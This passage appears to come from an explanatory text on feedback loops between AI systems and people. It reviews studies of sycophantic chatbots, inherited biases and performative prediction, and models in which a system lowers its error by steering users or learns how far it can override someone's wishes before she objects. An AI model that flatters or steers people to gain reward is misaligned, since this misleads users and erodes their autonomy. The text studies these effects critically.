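Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that information about the algorithm mattered most to participants who expected recommendations, as it should have if people were trying to get better ones. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of controls not mentioned in the instructions, such as pause.

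When they expected recommendations, frequent users of music services gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more for occasional users. Both people over 35 and younger people adjusted their behaviour, although the researchers had expected younger people to do so more.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. A student might similarly avoid asking a study assistant for a full solution before a deadline so that it keeps giving her hints for the rest of the week. An assistant that treats her choice as a direct sign of what she wants will infer that she did not want the solution.

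### Taking over a system's judgements

People can also change without meaning to. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. The main one had three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
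2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another fifty people judged 300 sets. After each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

In the third stage, people gave a first answer to each set before seeing the network's answer, and these first answers gradually became more biased towards "sad". The share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% before people interacted with the network to 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets with it and 61.4% in the last.

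The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If a network can learn nothing from the faces and 53% of its training answers are "sad", always answering "sad" will match 53% of them, which is better than guessing. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this slight imbalance, it always answered "sad". When they trained one on correct answers with a 3% bias added, its bias stayed at 3%.

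To compare AI with human influence, the researchers repeated the third stage, replacing the network's answers with those of people who had watched the first group's answers. They also told some participants that the network was a person, and others that the people were an AI. Each row of the table describes 50 participants. The last column compares their first answers with those they gave before meeting the partner.

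| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The small rise in the last row could be due to chance. Believing the partner was an AI made people much more willing to change an answer. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers. The network's answers were more biased than people's and probably more consistent, which would make their pattern easier to learn.

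Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the third group's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink. People also had no way to check their answers. In the first stage, people lost most of their bias through practice alone, and accurate feedback might have had the same effect in the third stage.

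The same process can make people more accurate. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error was 15.0 points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, they overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 alone. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying it.

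Longer exposure had larger effects. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, working only with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error by 3.6 points, and working only with the biased one raised the bias to 5.0 points. In the main dots experiment, participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Users' own reports are therefore a poor way to determine whether a system has changed them.

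Glickman and Sharot also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, viewed sets of the generated images for 1.5 seconds per set, and then chose again. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%.

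The researchers did not test how long any of these effects last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which 199 people classified images, and about half of the people had help from a biased AI. Those who had help kept making the AI's errors after it stopped, but only later in the same session, so this is still a short-term effect.

### Conversations with chatbots

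A chatbot can influence how people see their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

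The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to one that did not. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to do things like apologise.

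In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read one chatbot reply. The differences were 2.04 and 1.45 points. People's views of their own conflicts changed much less, so experiments with imagined situations may exaggerate a chatbot's influence.

Both experiments compare a flattering chatbot with one that doesn't flatter, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the first reassuring people and how much from the second making them doubt themselves. They also measured what people intended to do, but not whether those people later apologised. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and finds that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than humans do.

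People rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings will reward flattery, and the chatbot may then make its users more certain that they deserve to be flattered. How models can learn to manipulate users during training depends on the objective they are given.

The effect of flattery on people's judgements hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographic details and attitudes to AI. This suggests that flattery works on most people, not only on the naive. The study provides little evidence about rare and severe harm, because the researchers deliberately asked for fairly minor conflicts.

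Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that people with some mental health conditions are at greater risk from chatbots. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and a chatbot that agrees with those beliefs may strengthen them. These stronger beliefs then shape what the person types, which makes the chatbot's next replies more extreme. Isolated people may also talk to chatbots more and have fewer friends who would disagree with them.

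Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no people took part, this doesn't show how a patient would respond. Two of the researchers also report seeing similar patterns in their own clinical work. Such cases are a reason to investigate, but a clinician can't easily tell whether the chatbot caused the illness or the illness led the person to the chatbot. Surveys that find more loneliness among the people who use chatbots most also leave the direction of cause unclear.

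A few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can have a lasting effect on what people believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with a language model that used evidence to try to change their minds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. The conversations were designed to persuade, and the study measured belief in factual claims, so it doesn't show that ordinary chatbot use changes what people want.

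### Go players and speakers

Professional Go players provide evidence of change over years. Since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals have been able to study programs that play better than any human. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge the quality of each move. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were good more often than before.

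There was no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in how players train may have contributed. The measure of quality also came from the same kind of program that players were learning from. Still, the timing and the new moves make it likely that the programs caused much of the change. A model of professional play fitted to games from before 2016 would therefore be out of date, even if it was accurate when built.

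These players were experts who studied the programs to improve. People who use AI in place of their own judgement may get worse. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study that found relying on AI can make people worse at detecting fake news.

Chatbots may also be changing how people talk. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) reports, from transcripts of recorded talks, that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 speakers began to use words it favours, such as "delve", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some speakers were probably reading from notes that a chatbot had helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues, but the recordings don't show which. Even people who have never used a chatbot may have learned the words indirectly, which would make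 it hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. Developers can therefore no longer treat recent human speech as an independent record of how people talk without AI.

### Bots in human groups

An AI system can also affect people who never deal with it directly. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 groups. Each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' in a network, but could see only those neighbours. A group could easily get stuck when no single player could remove a clash without causing another.

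In some groups, three of the twenty players were simple bots. When the bots held central positions and occasionally picked a colour at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. They helped most when the problem was hard. Their random moves looked like mistakes to their neighbours but got the group out of dead ends, and people also began to coordinate better with one another. The benefit was found in one short game with a clear common goal, so it may not carry over to groups whose members want different things.

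When interests conflict, people often treat machines worse than they treat other people. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five of its economic games, which tested things like trust, fairness and cooperation, people more often made decisions that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people behaved more selfishly when some of the players were artificial.

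*The art of compensation* also describes an experiment with a group game in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a likely loss. In some groups, three of the six players were bots that had avoided the loss in earlier versions of the experiment. These mixed groups avoided the loss no more often than groups of six people, but the people in them earned more on average. People probably contributed less and let the bots make up the difference. A designer who assumed that people play with bots as they play with each other would have expected the mixed groups to avoid the loss more often.

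Interacting with AI systems may affect how people treat each other later. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* cites experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards. The experiments did not include a fair algorithm for comparison, so the cause could have been the unfairness or just the contact with a machine. Treiman and colleagues found roughly the opposite, that people who thought they were teaching an AI became more willing to reject unfair offers. People's beliefs about how a system uses their behaviour may matter more than whether it is an AI.

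### Recommenders in simulations

Recommender systems interact with millions of people for years, far longer than any laboratory experiment lasts. Few outside researchers can experiment on real platforms, so many simulate these interactions instead.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, built a simulation from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each time a simulated person chooses an item, they take one of the recommender's top 20 suggestions with probability $\eta$. Otherwise they choose for themselves from a list that is 40% popular items, 40% things they have chosen before and 20% things new to them. At the end of each simulated month, the recommender learns from everyone's choices. The researchers ran the simulation for 24 of these months with eight kinds of recommender and values of $\eta$ from 0 to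 1.

The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly across items and close to 1 when nearly all go to a few. For Amazon, total purchases became more concentrated as people followed more recommendations (higher $\eta$). With one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 at $\eta = 0$ to 0.95 at $\eta = 1$. When $\eta$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

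Other recommenders behaved differently. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, also sent customers towards less popular products. On Last.fm, total demand changed little with most recommenders. How similar people became also varied. For three of the recommenders on Amazon, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption, but on Last.fm the overlap never rose by more than about 15%.

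The results for individuals depend on the comparison. At the end of the 24 months, people who followed more recommendations generally had more evenly spread choices, but at any fixed $\eta$, each person's choices became less evenly spread over time. The team's earlier simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had concluded from Amazon data that recommenders make individuals' purchases more diverse, mainly among medium and heavy buyers. The 2026 paper calls this increase "illusory" because of the decline over time.

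Both findings can be true. A person who follows more recommendations may make more varied choices than one who follows fewer, while both people's choices become less varied over time. But the decline occurred at every value of $\eta$, apparently including 0, where nobody follows the recommender, so recommendations can't have caused it there. A simpler explanation is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people what they chose before.

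The Gini coefficient also measures only how evenly a person spreads choices across the items they have tried. Someone who plays two artists equally often gets the same score, 0, as someone who does so with fifty. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that with SpectralCF on Last.fm, the apparent gain in diversity came from people dividing their time differently among familiar artists.

The simulated people choose by a formula the researchers wrote, so the simulation can show how demand would shift if people followed that formula, but not that anyone came to like coffee more.

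### Recommenders in the field

Field experiments avoid this problem by changing what real users see, but their results conflict. In a Spotify experiment with about 900,000 users, Holtz and colleagues (2020) compared personalised podcast recommendations with a list of the most popular podcasts. Personalised recommendations made people listen to more podcasts, but they reduced the diversity of each person's listening by about 11.5% and made different people's listening less alike. This is nearly the opposite of the 2025 simulation, where individuals' choices became more varied and total demand became more concentrated. One reason may be that the list of popular podcasts already pushed everyone towards the same few, whereas simulated people who ignored the recommender chose partly from their own history.

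Large experiments on social media have found little effect on political attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 United States election. For three months, they replaced the usual algorithmic feed of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the usual feed.

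The null result is good evidence that three months of a different feed does not change the average user's politics much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the algorithm itself. Most participants had used an algorithmic feed for years, and removing it may not undo its earlier effects. The average change can also be close to zero when a small group changes, or when people change in opposite directions. Finally, the experiment altered only selected users' feeds, while their friends, the news media and the politicians they followed kept posting for an audience that still had algorithmic feeds.

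## Putting the agent's influence into the model

Experiments measure how people behave under policies that somebody has tried. To choose a new policy, an agent has to predict how people would behave under untried ones, and its existing data can lead it to predict wrongly. Economists ran into this problem when they used statistical models to advise governments.

### When a new policy changes behaviour

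In the 1970s, the main statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the models couldn't support this conclusion, however well they forecast the next few months. Without its random shocks, such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, b)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is what the government does, and $b$ is a list of numbers that describe how people respond, such as the share of extra income they spend. Economists estimated $b$ from past data and kept it fixed while they compared policies. But people's responses depend partly on what they expect the government to do. Lucas therefore replaced $b$ with $b(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the government's policy rule. With data gathered under one rule, economists can estimate $b$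 only for that rule.

In Lucas's account of inflation, sellers see the price of their own product but not prices everywhere else. When all prices rise unexpectedly, sellers partly mistake the rise for extra demand for their own product, so they produce more. Suppose output rises by half a percent for each point of unexpected inflation, and sellers expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and an economist with many such years of data will see a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government makes 4% its rule, sellers will come to expect it and the gain will disappear.

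The same thing can happen to the study assistant. Suppose it gives full solutions on request, and students make three failed attempts on only 5% of problems. Its designer decides to give full solutions only after three failed attempts, and expects to give very few. Under the new rule, a student who wants the solution can type three careless answers. Three failures were a sign that a student was stuck only because students had no reason to fake them under the old rule.

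Lucas recommended comparing fixed, well-understood rules, because people's responses are easier to predict when they know the policy. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Lucas's critique doesn't show how much behaviour will change in a particular case, so a designer needs a model of the response to estimate that.

### Predictions that change what they predict

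A prediction can act as a policy by changing the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast can still come true, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both lie between 0 and 1, an unbroken curve of outcomes against forecasts must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

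*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a predictive model, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model.

Suppose the study assistant predicts that a student will ask for a full solution with probability $\theta$, and displays that option more prominently when $\theta$ is higher. Students ask for it on 20% of problems without any promotion, and the rate with promotion is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$. The developer first fits $\theta$ to data from before the assistant existed, which gives 0.2. Once the assistant acts on this prediction, the rate rises to 0.3. Repeatedly retraining on the new data gives predictions of 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375, and the prediction eventually settles at 0.4.

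At 0.4 the prediction is exactly right, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, which means that the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Yet half of the requests at this point occur only because the assistant promotes full solutions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never challenge the model.

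Retraining settles only if people don't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues call $D$ $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon \, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

The distance $W_1$, called the earth mover's distance, is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the example, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 makes students ask on another 5% of problems, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The theorem also uses $\gamma$, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the prediction changes, and $\beta$, which measures how quickly its slope can change. Both are 1 for the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the student asks and 0 otherwise.

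Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In this example the bound is 0.5, and the distance to the stable point, 0.4, halves each round, from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025.

When people react more strongly, retraining may have nothing to converge to. For example, a road might jam whenever an app predicts it will be clear, because drivers flock to it, and stay clear whenever the app predicts a jam. If the developer retrains the app every day, its prediction will switch between clear and jammed forever.

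The framework also covers people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result, as the listeners did in the music experiment. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, who respond by changing details such as their number of credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these details were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy enough to change.

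### Lower error through more predictable people

A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as a model's expected loss on the data that result from its own use:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. In the study example, the risk is $0.10 + 0.05\theta$, which is 0.12 at the stable point and 0.10 at $\theta = 0$. A prediction of zero is wrong, since students still ask on 20% of problems, but its error is smaller because a choice that people make 20% of the time varies less than one they make 40% of the time.

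Minimising error therefore leads this assistant to stop promoting full solutions. But if students asked for them on 30% of problems without promotion, instead of 20%, the risk would be $0.15 - 0.05\theta$ and the optimum would be $\theta = 1$. The assistant would then promote full solutions as strongly as it can, and students would ask for them 80% of the time. In both cases the objective favours making students predictable, whether or not this helps them learn.

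Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in risk into learning, which means fitting current behaviour better, and steering, which means making behaviour easier to predict. When the first assistant switches from $\theta = 0.4$ to $\theta = 0$, its error on current behaviour rises from 0.12 to 0.20. The students then change their behaviour, which lowers the assistant's error to 0.10, so the whole gain comes from steering.

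Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable point and an optimum can't be further apart than $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound keeps the two close when people barely react to the model. In the study example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4, a large gap for a number that can only lie between 0 and 1.

Good calibration after deployment doesn't guarantee low performative risk either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of students ask when it predicts that 40% will. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can meet a demanding version of this standard on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

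The formula $0.2 + 0.5\theta$ also hides differences between students. Suppose half of them ignore promotion and always ask 20% of the time, while the other half ask at a rate of $0.2 + \theta$, up to 100%. One shared prediction still settles at 0.4. If the assistant keeps a separate prediction for each student, it stays at 0.2 for those who ignore promotion. For the others, repeated retraining raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1. The separate predictions end up more accurate for every student, partly because they have led the students who respond to promotion to ask for a full solution every time.

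### Adding the person's state to the decision process

Basic performative prediction has no memory, because using the same model always produces the same distribution of data. Under this assumption, a student who has received full solutions all autumn would behave like one who has received none as soon as the assistant treated them alike. A designer can represent lasting changes by including the person's state in the decision process.

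Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do this with the dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. They define it as $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. In this model, $\theta$ describes the person instead of the prediction. It is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and each has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function is

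$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition function gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the agent's action. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the human's reward parameter $\theta$ never changes.

For the study assistant, $\theta$ could be the student's type. Suppose each full solution has a 10% chance of turning a type A student into type B, and each hint has a 5% chance of turning a type B student into type A. After 20 full solutions, a student who began as type A has an 88% chance of being type B. If the assistant then gives her 20 hints, she still has a 31% chance of being type B.

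These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because nobody observes $\theta$ directly. An agent can still exploit such transitions without explicitly estimating them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to learn, at least implicitly, how users' preferences change, because those changes affect its future rewards.

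The transition function predicts what the assistant's actions will do to the student, but it doesn't determine which actions are best. A full solution is worth 0 to her as type A and 10 as type B, so the designer must still decide which type's evaluation to use.

### People who respond to the agent's plan

Influence can also work through what people do, even if what they want stays the same. Human drivers, for example, slow down when another car merges in front of them. Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and then kept out of the way, as though people were moving obstacles. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead had the car plan around people's reactions. Sadigh and colleagues write the car's plan as

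$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x_0, u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

The starting situation is $x_0$, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the robot car and the human driver. To evaluate a plan, the car computes the driver's best response to it under $R_H$, a reward function learned from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. The car then picks the plan whose outcome scores highest on its own reward function, $R_R$.

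This car merges ahead of the human, predicting that the human will brake, where a car that treats people as obstacles would merge behind. At a junction it backs up slightly so that the human will go first. The optimisation produced these signals without anyone programming them, and a user study suggested that real people respond to them as intended.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added actions that test the driver. For instance, the car may inch forward at a junction to learn from the driver's reaction how attentive or aggressive they are. The car learned more this way than by watching passively.

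The formula makes two strong assumptions: the driver responds as if she already knew the car's plan, and her reward function never changes. $R_R$ contains only what the designer puts there, so it doesn't penalise forcing someone to brake unless the designer includes a term for it.

#### People who can overrule the agent

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models a team in which a machine proposes each action and a person either allows it or overrides it, which takes some effort. In the paper's example, someone who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she will give in to temptation, take control and later regret it.

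The model represents this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away is worth $1/(1+\gamma t)$ of its full value. For example, suppose $\gamma = 1$, a doughnut is worth 5, and a vegan meal three steps after the doughnut is worth 10. When the doughnut is five steps away, the meal is worth 1.1 to her and the doughnut 0.8. When she reaches the shop, the meal is worth 2.5 and the doughnut 5, so her preference reverses. Exponential discounting, which an ordinary MDP uses, keeps the ratio between the two values constant, so a machine that assumed it would not predict the reversal.

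A better plan for the car is a detour, two steps longer, that avoids the shop. The person overrides an action only if

$$V(b) - Q(b, a) > c$$

where $b$ is her belief about the situation, $V$ is the value she expects from acting as she thinks best, $Q$ is the value she expects if she lets the machine take action $a$, and $c$ is the cost of overriding. The machine starts with a range of possible models of the person and uses Bayes' rule to narrow it as it sees what she allows.

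In simulations, the machine could steer people towards better decisions when their incentives left it room to do so. The simulated people followed the model, so the experiments don't show whether real people would accept being steered. A machine that has learned $c$ can also calculate how far it can depart from someone's wishes before she bothers to object. That helps a person who has asked for protection from temptation, but a seller could use the same calculation to tempt her.

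#### Helping people who give up too early

In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) study goals that take long effort with little immediate reward, such as completing physical therapy or an online course. They model the person as planning in their own MDP, where the best policy may never reach the goal. The AI can temporarily change this MDP. It might encourage the person to imagine the future vividly, which raises their discount factor, or make the work less burdensome.

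In the simplest case, every session of work brings the person one step closer to the goal. The value of working until they reach it is then

$$V = \gamma^k r_g - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

where $k$ is the number of sessions left, $r_g$ the value of the goal and $c$ the burden of one session. Take a student with three sessions left, and suppose that giving up is worth 0 to her. She will work only if $V$ is positive.

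| Student | $\gamma$ | Goal | Burden | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Impatient, but helped to think ahead | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Impatient, with easier sessions | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Patient, but less interested in the goal | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

The students in the first and last rows both give up, but for different reasons. Helping the last student to think ahead wouldn't change her decision, because the goal isn't worth three sessions to her even if she is perfectly patient. Nofshin (2024) acknowledges in *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* that behaviour in a single environment can't distinguish a short-sighted person from one who sees little value in the goal. An AI that guesses wrong may treat a considered decision to quit as a mistake.

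People with the same patience can also need different help. Nofshin and colleagues give an example of two very short-sighted people. The best policy is to intervene only at the last step before the goal for the one with a heavy burden, and at every step except that one for the one with a light burden.

The AI has so few numbers to learn that it can adapt to someone within tens to hundreds of interactions, at least in simulation. But such a simple model leaves out most feedback effects. In the model, each intervention wears off after one step, and people don't learn or get used to interventions. In reality, a student who has seen the same encouraging message fifty times will probably respond less than she did at first.

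### Default answers and unusual tastes

People also differ in how much they need to tell an AI system to get what they want. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who each have an ideal result, such as an essay in their own style. A user can accept the system's default output, put effort into describing their taste, or do the work alone.

In a simplified version, let $d$ be the distance between a user's taste and the default. Accepting the default gives a loss of $d^2$. Describing one's taste takes 1 unit of effort and halves the distance, for a total loss of $1 + d^2/4$. Working alone takes 3 units of effort and gives exactly the desired result, for a loss of 3. To minimise their loss, someone at $d = 1$ accepts the default and someone at $d = 2$ describes their taste, and both end up 1 away from what they wanted. Someone at $d = 2.8$ also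 describes their taste and ends up 1.4 away. Someone at $d = 3$ works alone and ends up 0 away.

The users whose results differ most from their taste are therefore unusual, but not unusual enough to give up on the system. Castro and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where users choose how much information to share. They also prove that when everyone uses the system, results vary less than tastes do.

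An agent that learns from these results will underestimate how much people differ. It may treat an accepted default as a sign of satisfaction when the user just didn't think it was worth the effort to explain what they wanted. If the next version learns from the results, its estimate of what people want narrows, and unusual users have to work harder to be understood. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". In their model, if everyone uses the system and tastes lie within fixed limits, all results eventually become identical. Sensible choices by users are enough to cause this, even if the AI makes no errors.

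People who work alone prevent a complete collapse, because their results put variety back into the training data. Making it easier for users to describe their tastes also helps, as does training on work by people with distinctive tastes. Removing unusual views from the training data harms the people who hold them and barely benefits anyone else, since users with common tastes accept the default either way.

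The model takes each person's taste as fixed, so it explains how behaviour can become uniform while tastes stay as varied as before. A developer who saw only the behaviour couldn't tell this apart from a real change in taste.

### Values that change while an assistant learns them

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, let the values themselves change. Each person has a personal AI assistant, and three lists of numbers describe the situation: the person's values $V$, the assistant's model of those values $M$, and the values $E$ that would suit current social conditions best. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the updates are

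$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The person learns from experience at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls them back towards its model $M$ with strength $\alpha$ and updates $M$ at rate $\lambda$. Because $M$ is an average of the person's past values, the assistant always pulls them towards those values.

If conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, the person's values end up behind them by

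$$\text{lag} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\frac{v}{w}$$

Without the assistant's influence ($\alpha = 0$), the lag is $v/w$. With the default settings, where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag from 0.04 to 0.08.

The person would find this hard to notice. The gap between their values and the assistant's model of those values is $v/\lambda$, which is only 0.02 and doesn't depend on $\alpha$. In the model, people stop using an assistant when this gap grows, so at the default settings they would keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the person and the assistant agree while both fall behind.

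They also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People with a weak assistant ($\alpha = 0.1$) adapted quickly, but those with a strong one ($\alpha = 0.5$) remained badly adapted and kept using it. Recovery was much quicker when the assistant updated faster.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The assistant has no information about the world except the person's past values, so it can only slow the person's adaptation. An assistant that detected changing conditions before its user did might speed it up instead. The model also assumes that it is good for people to match their surroundings, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. They call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures only how strongly the assistant influences the person. The simulation uses no human data, so the size of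 $\alpha$ for any real assistant remains unknown.

### Estimating an agent's influence

To use any of these models, a developer has to estimate how strongly people respond to the system. A system's influence is the difference between how people behave with it and how the same people would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe both, and records from a running system can be a poor substitute.

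Suppose the study assistant promotes full solutions only to type B students. The table shows how often each type would ask for a full solution with and without promotion.

| | Without promotion | With promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10% | 30% |
| Type B | 40% | 60% |

Promotion raises the rate by 20 percentage points for both types. But the records contain only type A students without promotion, whose rate is 10%, and type B students with promotion, whose rate is 60%. A developer who compares the two will estimate an effect of 50 points, although 30 of those points come from a difference in taste. A developer who ignores promotion will attribute its effect to taste, and conclude that type B students want full solutions 60% of the time, when the rate without promotion is 40%.

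More records of the same kind won't help, because they never fill the two empty cells. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the use of a predictive model as a causal intervention, in which the prediction is one of the causes of the outcome. If the prediction depends only on a student's recorded characteristics, two students with the same characteristics always get the same treatment, so the developer can't compare how such students respond to different treatments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly argue that data from a stable model generally provide no information about how people would behave under a different model.

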